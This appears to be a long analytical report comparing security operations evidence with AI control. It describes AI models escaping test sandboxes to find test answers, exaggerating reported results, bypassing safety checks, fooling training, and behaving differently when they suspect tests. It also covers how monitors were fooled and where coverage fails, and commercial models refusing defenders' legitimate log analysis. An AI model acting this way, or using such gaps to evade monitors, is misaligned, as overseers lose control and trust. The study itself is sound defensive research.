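Security analysts can judge alarms fairly well when asked to concentrate. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 staff at a security operations centre (SOC) real alarms from that centre. The staff correctly separated true alarms from false ones in 83% of cases, but they could rarely give a correct justification. They knew the researchers were studying their decisions, so the result measures skill more than vigilance. It suggests that alarm volume and fatigue cause much of the problem on an ordinary shift. However, a correct decision without a sound reason is hard for a colleague to check, and instincts formed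 on familiar alarms may fail on a new kind of attack.

Cutting false alarms can also create blind spots, because staff often do it by writing exceptions that make a detector ignore certain activity. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that these exceptions accumulate in collections of detection rules and persist. Attackers can use an exception to avoid detection even after it has outlived its purpose. CISA's red team used the federal agency's exceptions to decide where to hide its files.

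### Training employees to spot phishing

Many organisations also ask ordinary employees to watch for attacks, usually phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. The University of California San Diego tells its staff to "Be a Human Firewall". *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works among 19,789 employees of the university's health system.

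Each month for eight months, the health system sent every employee one of ten simulated phishing emails. It randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training or to none. Anyone in a training group who clicked the link saw a page of advice or an interactive exercise, while people in the control group saw only an error message. On average, training lowered the share of people who clicked by 1.7 percentage points. Click rates did not differ significantly with how recently employees had completed their compulsory annual security course.

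The choice of email mattered far more than the training. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about holiday policy. An attacker who sends the holiday message to ten people has about a 97% chance of at least one click, even if training lowers the click rate by 1.7 points. By the eighth month, 56% of employees had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven emails.

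One reason for the small effect is that employees hardly looked at the training. Over half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24%. Those who completed an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click later than those who left it unfinished, though people who finish them may be more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues also describe a study by Lain and colleagues in which a warning about the consequences of failing future tests worked as well as training. The warning's effect resembles that of planted targets, since both remind people that a threat may be present.

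The trial also included an accidental test of automatic blocking. The health system had set its email filter to let the simulated messages through, but in the third and fourth months it misconfigured the filter for part of the control group, about 1,000 people each time. The filter quarantined nearly all of the messages to those employees. Ho and colleagues excluded these results from their analysis, but the filter clearly prevented far more clicks than training did.

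This overstates the protection against a capable attacker, who would write a new message and might test it against the same filter first. Even an excellent filter leaves some work for people. HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) reports that the health system receives about 30 million emails a month and that its filter blocks half. It calculates that a 99.9% success rate would still let roughly 15,000 potentially malicious emails through. Still, of the remedies tested on real staff or networks, automatic blocking has the clearest measured effect, both here and at the Polish plant, where decoy files stopped the wiper.

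### Help from machines and the risk of trusting it

Software can also help people notice rare targets while leaving the decision to them. The best evidence comes from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of breast screening in 105,934 women in Sweden. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other group, AI determined whether one or two radiologists should read each scan, and it helped them spot signs of cancer.

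Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, so AI support cut the share of missed cancers by about a quarter. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, and the radiologists had less reading to do with AI. This result is better than those of most attempts to make people search harder. Sorting the scans may have helped by directing more attention to those most likely to show cancer, which would also make cancer less rare in the scans the radiologists read.

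The effect on later illness is less certain. The rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings fell from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 women, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. Detecting more cancers doesn't by itself prove that the harm fell, and the same is true of detecting more intruders.

Tumours also don't adapt to the screener, whereas a capable attacker can look for activity that the software misses. This makes it risky for people to trust the software too much. Suppose an analyst working alone would catch 70% of attacks. With software that flags 90% of attacks, the analyst confirms every flagged attack but checks unflagged activity so briefly that they catch only 20% of the attacks the software missed. Together they catch 92% of attacks, but an attacker who always uses methods the software misses now faces a 20% chance of detection instead of 70%.

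The mammography trial measured the combined effect of useful advice and any over-trust, so it can't show how well radiologists did on the cancers that the AI missed. The rare-target experiments suggest a reason for concern, because people search less thoroughly when they expect to find nothing, and they have good reason to expect that when a reliable tool has just cleared a case. Alahmadi and colleagues found that security analysts begin checking an alarm with the tools they consider reliable, so they may look later or more briefly at evidence that appears only in a less trusted tool.

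Analysts who work with language models may be more cautious. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* describes a long-running study in a working security operations centre, where analysts used the models to gather context and make sense of events but seldom to reach a final decision. It recommends that models present evidence without recommendations. Analysts can then check that evidence, but this protects against an adversary only if the model has included the evidence that matters.

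## How an AI adversary differs from the attackers in the record

The intruders and testers described so far were people, even when software did some of their work. AI models can now carry out whole intrusions, which makes them a new kind of outside attacker. AI control instead deals with a model that works for the organisation it might attack. Tests of AI attackers show how skilled such a model could be, but its overseers would have powers over it that no network defender has over a foreign hacker.

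### Breaking into networks without help

On December 1, 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had taken over Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it had built. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run without human help. The models had to find their own way in because AISI had not planted one. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the median cost of a successful run as $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes.

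Earlier models had struggled with easier networks only months before:

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Full takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
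| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones is a small, weakly defended network. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack on it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes Anthropic's model as the first to complete the attack. In April the same model could not finish Cooling Tower, which includes operational technology, but a newer version finished it in tests that AISI reported in May. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed on Zero Energy, although AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

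GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so its true success rate on this network is very probably above 78%. An attacker could buy 100 such runs for about $17,000, so repeated attempts no longer require a large staff.

Several conditions helped the models. AISI tested them without the safeguards that normally limit their help with hacking. A setup error gave them more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, but no login credentials. The network was smaller than most companies' networks, and it had automated security controls but no security team watching it.

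The test is therefore strong evidence about barriers but almost none about monitoring. Britain's NCSC advised on the network and experts reviewed its security design, yet the barriers failed in all 23 completed runs against the two Astra models. The runs don't show how often a security team would have noticed the models or whether it would have responded in time. The models also had no reason to avoid setting off alerts; AISI had said of its earlier ranges that models weren't penalized for doing so.

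Other test results are more favorable to defenders. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 attack challenges (38%) built on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. That is a large improvement, but GPT-6 Astra still failed most of the challenges.

### Tests with active defenders

RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* found that AI lets people with little training carry out attacks. It recommends that tests of AI attackers include defenders who respond.

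Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, ran such tests with AI on both sides. Their attacker was Claude Opus 4.6, the second-best model in AISI's April test. It had an hour to capture "flags", markers that stand for valuable data, while AI defenders tried to stop it. They report one result for most arrangements:

| Defence | Flags lost, 6-machine network | Flags lost, 30-machine network |
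|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| AI defender on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| AI defender on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One AI defender with control of every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

Guarding one machine hardly helped, because the attacker used another, unwatched machine with the same weakness. Guarding the whole network worked completely, and a single defender with control of every machine cost about $1 to $7 to run.

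But the defenders won mostly by putting up barriers before the attacker got established. They finished their first round of changes within 15 minutes, while an unopposed attacker needed more than 20 minutes to capture its first flag, so they did not have to notice an intruder. On the 30-machine network, they also locked down the machines so tightly that every server became unreachable. A real company that did this would shut down its own services, much as Ukraine's justice ministry did with the state registers.

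The same researchers then used larger exercises designed for military and corporate training. The AI defender had a 30-minute head start, a full plan of the network and every administrator's password. In a military scenario, the defender reduced the number of machines the attacker took from all 16 to none. In a company scenario, it slowed the attacker by a factor of three and reduced the number of machines taken by 45%.

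A smaller model defending the company network noticed the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 did. Early detection did not help in this run, because the model failed to replace the passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. In their summary, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0 and 55%, but that range excludes this run and every run with a single guarded machine.

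A fairer contest would require the defenders to keep their services working. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2025) set AI attackers against AI defenders under that rule and reported no statistically significant difference between the two sides. This suggests that much of the defenders' advantage in the newer tests came from being allowed to shut everything down.

AI defenders have done worse when they had to find an attack in logs. Security Today (2026) describes a test by Simbian, a security vendor, in which 11 models searched realistic logs. None passed, and the best, again Opus 4.6, found an average of 46% of the evidence for each type of attacker behaviour. Because of the intruder's dilemma, a model that misses half of the traces could still notice most attacks, provided it doesn't raise so many false alarms that the real ones are overlooked.

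All of these tests used models that the Astra models have since overtaken. Better models may improve both attackers and monitors, but not necessarily by the same amount.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Attacks on real organisations provide evidence about defenders who had to keep work and services running. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using its model Claude to break into technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets and "a handful" of confirmed successes. If a handful means three to six, the group succeeded against about 10 to 20% of its targets.

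People chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as whether to move from exploring a network to attacking it and what data to take. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. The model also exaggerated its results, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its output.

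The group disguised its requests as ordinary security testing, and each looked legitimate alone, but the scale of the sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect the campaign. As with alerts grouped by machine, the pattern was easier to recognise than any single event. Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the campaign, closed accounts as it found them and warned victims.

Monitoring succeeded here, but it was done by the model's supplier rather than the organisations under attack, and it came too late for some of them. The group had already taken data, and there were signs that it had passed its access on to other teams. The supplier can also watch only its own service, so it would not have seen the group at all if the group had run a model on its own computers.

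### More attacks or better ones

Maschmeyer thinks cases like this show that AI lets attackers run more attacks with fewer people, but doesn't make them much better at breaking in reliably, producing the intended result or avoiding detection. He points out that the 2025 campaign relied on well-known tools, which a well-equipped defender should recognise.

He also compares two thefts from the Mexican government. A small group that used AI models took 150 gigabytes of data, but a month earlier human hackers had taken more than 15 times as much. The amount of data is a crude measure, since a few files may matter more than the rest, but the comparison counts against the idea that AI gave the group unusual power.

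Later results have weakened one half of the argument Maschmeyer made in April 2026. He expected models to struggle with original work, but AISI saw both Astra models carry out "original and experimental security research" on Zero Energy. Zero Energy had no security team to deceive, so it did not test the other half of his argument, which concerns deception. It is still unclear whether AI helps attackers beat defenders who are watching.

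In July 2026, an AI system entered part of the production network at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It stole credentials and spread to several groups of servers over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to sort its alerts, and several signals taken together revealed the intruder. Staff then removed it, rebuilt the affected machines and found no sign that it had tampered with the public models and data.

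OpenAI (2026) later identified the intruder as a group of its own models, which had broken out of an isolated test environment to look for the test's answers. Measured against the four results, Hugging Face failed to keep the intruder out, detected it with its own monitoring and contained it, but apparently did not deny it the objective, because the models had already reached the answers. Hugging Face then changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests it had been less ready at weekends.

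### AI on the defenders' side

AI also helped Hugging Face investigate. The intruder left a log of more than 17,000 events, which would take a person about seven working weeks to review at one minute per event. The company's analysis agents did the work in hours.

When Hugging Face tried to analyse the material with commercial models, they refused because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from someone carrying one out. The company instead used an openly available model on its own machines, and it advises other organisations to have one ready before an incident.

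Other defenders use AI to strengthen barriers before anyone attacks. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, they are trying to find flaws before attackers do. The UK Government held weekly sessions in which its teams used advanced models to look for flaws in public government code. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a similar search of the institute's own research systems.

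Deciding how to respond is the slowest part of defence. *BlueSTAR* (2026) points out that many organisations automate detection and prepared responses but still leave people to choose among them. That made sense when attackers worked at human speed. Automating the choice would save time, but a fast wrong decision can cancel the benefit of fast detection, as the small model that locked itself out shows.

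### A monitored model compared with an intruder

In the July incident, the models were outside intruders to Hugging Face, which could only block them. They were closer to insiders at OpenAI, where they ran on the company's machines and under its authority. The table compares a model in this second position with a human intruder.

| Difference | Whom it helps | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers can record all of the model's actions | Overseers | Observed, but a record does not guarantee attention |
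| They can pause or withdraw the model | Overseers | Observed, after the harm |
| They can copy and rerun it to count misbehaviour | Overseers | Measured in simulations |
| They can retrain it | Overseers | Argued, for a model that hides its aims |
| It has no foreign refuge | Overseers | Argued, and only while it stays on their machines |
| It is already inside and does useful work | The model | Observed with human insiders, argued for models |
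| It acts faster than people can review | The model | Measured |
| Many copies share the same dispositions | Either | Argued |
| It may know how its overseers watch it | The model | Mostly argued |
| It may suspect a test | The model | Observed, but its effect is mostly argued |

### The overseers' powers

Human intruders plan on their own computers and often delete log entries on their victims' computers, as Volt Typhoon did. An AI model's actions, and often its written reasoning, pass through machines that its overseers own. The overseers can therefore keep a full record and store it where the model can't edit it.

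A record of an agent's activity still helps only if someone reads it. OpenAI says its own security team discovered the activity in July, but Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face* cites a Reuters report in which unnamed sources said the company did not notice it for a week. Both accounts could be true. OpenAI had deliberately left its usual safeguards off for the test and has since promised better monitoring of such tests, so the incident is weak evidence of what prepared overseers would miss. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in the same month AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and found that AI agents under test had acted against real people and organisations without permission.

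The power to pause a model could help more than the records do. In the ten-step attack, a slow response nearly doubled the attacker's chance of escape. An overseer can remove that delay by linking the alarm to an automatic pause. A defender can't pause a hacker in another country, and has to find and close the hacker's access piece by piece.

When most alarms are false, most pauses interrupt useful work needlessly. Most security operations centres avoid automatic responses for the same reason. A pause also can't undo a harm that takes one step. OpenAI deactivated the more advanced of the models involved in the July incident and restricted access to it only after the intrusion was over.

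Testers can copy an AI model, run it through the same situation a thousand times and count how often it attacks. Network defenders have no real equivalent, because they cannot do this with a state hacking unit. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports one such rate, from tests that touched no real systems. However much weight the figure deserves, it is a direct measurement of a kind that intrusion statistics could not provide.

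These tests are also far larger than any red team exercise. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If a test of that size found no misbehaviour, overseers could be about 95% confident that the true rate on such tasks was below one in 18,000. A model that misbehaved at just under that rate would still do so about 55 times in a million tasks. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in a simulation as in real use.

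Overseers can retrain a model after they catch it, which would be like changing a captured spy's loyalties. But they can check the result only by observing the model's behaviour. Training might remove the motive or only teach the model to avoid whatever got it caught, and the two outcomes could look the same for a long time.

Overseers benefit from a model's lack of a foreign refuge only while it runs solely on their machines. If the model copied itself elsewhere, or thieves took it, the overseers could no longer pause it and would face an ordinary outside attacker. The July models had not moved out of OpenAI's reach in this way, but they had begun using outside services, and other companies had to be told.

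### The model's advantages

A model working for its overseers starts with access that most intruders take weeks to gain. Lohn notes that insiders can do great damage with less technical skill because they already have access. Zero Energy's setup error gave the models a little of this advantage, and an AI employee would have much more, including valid credentials and a legitimate reason to use them.

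Doing useful work also helps an attacker stay hidden. The North Korean IT workers went undetected for months mainly by doing their jobs, and a model that writes code all day would produce just as much legitimate activity for a monitor to sort through. The model is at a disadvantage in planning, though, because it can plan only where its overseers can, in principle, record it, whereas a human insider can plan at home or meet an accomplice in a café.

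The model's best-measured advantage is speed. At its peak, the 2025 campaign made several requests a second. Attackers can act faster than an analyst without AI, as the 22-second hand-offs between criminal groups show, but those hand-offs depend on tools prepared beforehand. A model can decide on its next step nearly as quickly. Overseers can respond by making the model wait before certain actions. They can build this delay into the system, which defenders can't do with an intruder, but it slows the work.

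The effect of running many copies is harder to judge. Suppose 20 copies of a model each attempt something forbidden, and monitoring has a 20% chance of catching each attempt. If detections are independent, the overseers have about a 99% chance of catching at least one. Because the copies share the same dispositions, one capture is evidence against all of them, and the overseers can pause all 20. Defenders who catch one member of a state hacking unit get no such evidence about the other members and cannot stop them all.

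On average, though, 16 of the 20 attempts would go unnoticed. These odds favour the overseers if harm builds up slowly, but the model if a single success is enough. The attempts also wouldn't really be independent, because copies given similar tasks are likely to choose similar methods. If the monitor cannot recognise a method, it may miss every copy that uses it.

Copies of a model may not need to communicate to build on each other's work. RAND's researchers saw one model use progress that a different model had already made on the same target. Clearing a model's memory after each task may therefore achieve less than overseers expect if the model's changes to the system remain.

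All of this would be worse if the model knew how it was being monitored, as it was when CISA's red team read the federal agency's detection rules. A model might gain similar knowledge from published research or from working on the code that monitors it. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues observed agents obtaining prompts they had not been given, and kept attacker and defender on separate machines to prevent this. Their observation shows that an agent can come across such information, but not that a deployed model would look for it or use it well.

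### When the model suspects a test

Overseers' greatest advantage is that they can rerun a model and count what it does, but this depends on the model treating tests as real. Evaluators have often seen recent models write that a task may be a test. The July models had plainly identified the task as a test, since they were searching for its answers, and they misbehaved anyway. One of Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' attackers likewise found published solutions to its exercise, and the researchers discarded five of its 19 flags.

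In these cases, models cheated on tests they had recognised. A model that misbehaves only when it does not suspect a test would be more worrying. Suppose such a model misbehaves in 1% of the tasks it believes are real, and recognises 95% of tests. In 54,000 simulated tasks, it would mistake 2,700 for real ones and misbehave in about 27 of them. The overseers would calculate a rate of 0.05%, a twentieth of the true rate.

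Evaluators would still have 27 incidents to study, which is more evidence than most intelligence agencies get about an opponent's methods. If the model recognised every test, they would have none, and its results would look the same as a trustworthy model's. Human insiders can also behave well while they think someone is watching, but employers don't judge loyalty mainly by putting employees through simulated working days.

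## What the evidence implies for controlling a model that may be adversarial

A company that cannot tell whether a model is trustworthy or only behaves well in tests still has to decide how to use it. Any control protocol the company chooses will rest on five assumptions: that monitoring covers every route by which the model could do harm, that alerts lead to prompt action, that the model gets few attempts before someone catches it, that the monitor can recognise what the model is doing, and that the company can undo any damage. The security record gives reasons to doubt all five, though overseers' powers over a model make some of them easier to satisfy.

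### Routes that nobody monitors

The assumption about coverage has the least support in the evidence. CISA's red team and Chinese state hackers stayed hidden for long periods on machines that few people were watching, at organisations that often monitored other parts of their networks.

Overseers could in principle record everything a model does on their machines, but an AI company runs models in many places, and in 2026 Anthropic found that its monitoring had missed some of those places. In July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models, during hacking tests, gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to outsiders. The tests ran in another company's environment. The models had been told that there was no internet access, but someone had left the connection open by mistake. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had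 relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It monitored its internal coding agents but generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the evaluations had run.

The search for further incidents was also incomplete. Anthropic had found the three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across the set in August while assembling material for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and assesses their risks. That was at least 182 days after the incident, compared with Mandiant's 122-day median for espionage, even though Anthropic had the record all along.

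Automatic barriers can also have gaps. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that between May 2025 and April 2026, those filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms. The filters guard against human misuse rather than a hostile model, but the case shows that someone still has to check that an automatic block is switched on. At one of CISA's targets, someone had disabled an alert that everyone believed was working. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August disclosures, also lists unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

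Defenders should therefore close routes instead of trying to watch them all. Anthropic now blocks outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, and has cut the number of people and programs with standing access to model weights (the files that make up a model) or customer data. Unlike a monitor, which covers only the routes someone has connected to it, a default block also covers routes nobody thought of. But a block fails if the adversary can change it, as the attackers could once they controlled the firewalls at the Polish wind farms. A model that helps maintain a company's network should therefore not be able to change the rules that confine it.

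### From alert to action

Most monitoring of AI agents inside companies happens after the agent has acted. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual arrangement, in which separate AI models read transcripts and flag suspicious activity, then human reviewers judge each flag and choose a response. This resembles a security operations centre and has some of the same weaknesses.

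Anthropic checks the tasks it uses to train its models, because faulty tasks can teach a model to cheat. By spring 2026, faults were accumulating faster than staff could judge and fix them. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed valid flags as false positives, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. A hostile model would benefit from the same mistake, although these flags concerned faulty tasks rather than attacks.

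Low base rates make the mistake more likely. Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 found the model getting around safety checks, or starting helper agents with permission checks turned off, in fewer than 0.01% of the responses examined. All of these cases were attempts to finish a user's task. If a monitor wrongly flagged one harmless response in 1,000, reviewers would see at least ten false alarms for every true one. Deliberate sabotage would presumably be rarer still.

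Overseers can avoid part of this problem by having the alarm block the action automatically. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for a model trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It stops the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. As with the decoy files at the Polish plant, nobody has to make a decision in time. This arrangement suits a test environment because ending one test by mistake does less harm than blocking an agent in the middle of a week's engineering work.

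Adding reviewers can make it less clear who must decide what to do next. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine, made up of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Anthropic model. In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for software that caught at least 95% of cases but also set a cost limit that made this impossible, so the agents had to choose between the two. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents.

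Two less capable models had gaps of only one to five points. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview's gap was three points, the smallest of the five models tested. Good results from one agent therefore don't reliably predict how a team of identical agents will perform.

Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the finished software less often. When they saw that it would miss patients, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Adjusting for whether any agent tested the software, noticed harm and tried to fix it reduced the difference to four points. The same behaviour appeared in the news task but explained less of the gap there.

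Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to write down the safety requirements and put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change any part of it.

The agents in this study were all cooperative Claude models, and they were writing software rather than monitoring anyone, so applying the result to monitors is an extrapolation. Still, the result resembles the split between administrators and security staff at the federal agency. A control protocol should name the person who is responsible for each alert and has the power to pause the model.

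That person also needs to have practised a prepared response, like those that seemed to help American navy crews. One of CISA's targets kept an important server running during the red team's attack because so many other systems depended on it. AI companies may face a similar choice, since METR found that agents already do significant engineering work for them. A company that has never tried working without its best model for a week may hesitate to withdraw it on uncertain evidence.

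### How many attempts a model gets

Suppose a protocol catches a share c of a model's harmful attempts, the rest succeed, and the company withdraws the model after the first catch. On average, the model succeeds (1 − c)/c times before it is caught. If the monitor flags half of all attempts and reviewers act on every flag, the average is one success. The average rises to three if reviewers dismiss half of the valid flags, and to nine if they dismiss four-fifths.

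Evidence from computer security gives little support for assuming that attackers get few attempts. Volt Typhoon kept working after governments exposed it, because nobody could arrest its members. The assumption is far more reasonable for AI control, because developers can withdraw a model. A model also learns less from a failure than a human intruder does, because it normally starts each task with no memory of the last one unless the system saves its notes.

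Training is the exception, because a model may go through many thousands of attempts there, and each result changes its behaviour. A monitor that penalises a model during training could teach it to evade the monitor instead of avoiding misconduct. Anthropic says that, for this reason, it modified the version of its new classifier that runs in training.

A company also has to decide what counts as being caught. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the cases involved American government websites. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. Few companies would withdraw a model over such an incident, and if small violations don't count,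 a model can commit many of them without being treated as caught.

Ideally, overseers would first catch a model misbehaving in testing, where an attempt does no harm, but testing before release is short. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before wider internal use of Mythos Preview, and that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored use. The institute concludes that control should centre on releasing models in stages, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated decisions about whether to keep authorising a model. Releasing in stages limits how much a model can reach before overseers have seen much of its behaviour.

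### Whether the monitor can keep up

In network security, defenders often lose to attackers who understand the defences better than they do. But it isn't clear that a monitor must match the attacker's general ability. In Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' exercises, a smaller model noticed the attacker ten times faster than a stronger model did, but lost because it responded badly.

Direct tests suggest that a monitor's ability relative to the agent's matters. METR gave AI agents a second task to pursue alongside an ordinary one, and asked another model to spot which agents were doing this. The early 2026 edition of METR's *Progress Report* shows that the monitor's accuracy depended on how strong it was compared with the agent. A company that upgrades its agents but not its monitors may therefore lose protection.

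In the most realistic test so far, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic pretending to be a hostile Claude (80,000 Hours, *Landmark new METR report*). METR's *Progress Report* (June 2026) says the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the plot almost immediately. METR concluded that models at the time would find it very hard to do the same, because they needed written reasoning to solve hard problems.

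Overseers can read a model's plans, an advantage network defenders rarely have over attackers, but this advantage is shrinking. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. METR's reassurance was based on models from February and March 2026, so it applies less well to Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra.

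Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, might replace some of what overseers are losing. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. In the December update, Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They could still serve as the kind of complementary layer that Littlewood and Strigini recommend, because they may catch a plan that the model never writes down.

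Companies can measure some of this by slipping transcripts of known misbehaviour into the stream, then counting how many the monitor flags and how many of those flags lead a reviewer to act. As with planted X-ray images, reviewers would probably become more alert mainly to the kinds of misbehaviour planted, so testers should keep changing the kinds they plant.

### Undoing the damage

The recoveries at Kyivstar and the smaller Polish heat plant are the best support for the assumption that defenders can undo damage. They worked because the damage was visible and someone had kept clean copies.

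A model can be restored in a similar way. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to fool its training process. The model had begun writing notes to a "reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to an earlier copy and changed the tasks that had taught the habit. Changing the tasks mattered because training an earlier copy in the same way may produce the same result. Removing the original cause would also have mattered for the Ukrainian organisations to which intruders returned.

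The rollback lost only three days because someone noticed the behaviour early. Slow sabotage would be harder to reverse. GovAI notes the concern that a misaligned model could sabotage research into the risks of AI. If it did this by quietly producing poor work, nobody could tell when the damage began, and later decisions might already depend on the false results.

Scheduled resets can limit what a model accumulates. The company can give each task a fresh environment and passwords that soon expire, then wipe the environment when the task ends. The reset also has to include shared files. As in FlipIt, this works even if the defender detects nothing. A reset removes stolen passwords and hidden changes, but the company then lets the same model back in for the next task, whereas an attacker in FlipIt has to spend resources to regain access.

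Some actions can't be undone. Deleting a model's environment does not recover secret files that the model has already sent to an outside server. For such actions, the chance that the first attempt succeeds, 1 − c, matters more than the average number of successes before a catch. A monitor that catches 90% of attempts leaves a 10% chance of permanent harm from a single attempt, so these actions have to be blocked or required to pass a check before they happen.

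### Whether one catch is enough

Some researchers think that catching a model attempting an attack even once could completely change the developer's situation. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI control, argued in *Catching AIs red-handed* (2024) that it would give developers evidence of the model's aims and examples to train against. A developer could then study the model, restrict it, retrain it or withdraw every copy.

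Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the same conclusion, though more cautiously. It separates harms the company can reverse from those it cannot. It concludes that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from misalignment that the company knows about or that appears only in some circumstances. It calls successful mitigation only "somewhat likely" for hidden misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, although it considers such misalignment very unlikely to exist. This last case most resembles the adversary that control protocols assume, and here Anthropic relies more on the model being trustworthy than on catching it misbehaving.

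METR's findings also support the optimists. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. Catching an agent once could start such an investigation, much as a specific warning helped the defenders in CISA's 2024 account.

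The weak point is recognising that a model caught breaking a rule is hostile. Overseers usually find that such a model was trying to finish its task. Anthropic blamed the July incidents on motivated reasoning and recklessness, paused some tests, added safeguards and resumed. That was a reasonable response to a reckless model, but a hostile model caught in a similar act would look much the same and would benefit from presenting itself as overeager. Rerunning the situation with small changes may show whether the model is reckless or hostile, but not if it recognises the reruns as tests.

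Retraining a model against one discovered plot may also fail to remove the motive behind it. Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that were open to cheating, to see what happens without its usual quality checks. In simulations, the model attacked outside systems and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat. The experiment shows how strongly faulty training can spread bad behaviour, which gives some hope that better training can prevent it, but it doesn't show that retraining against a single plot would remove the motive.

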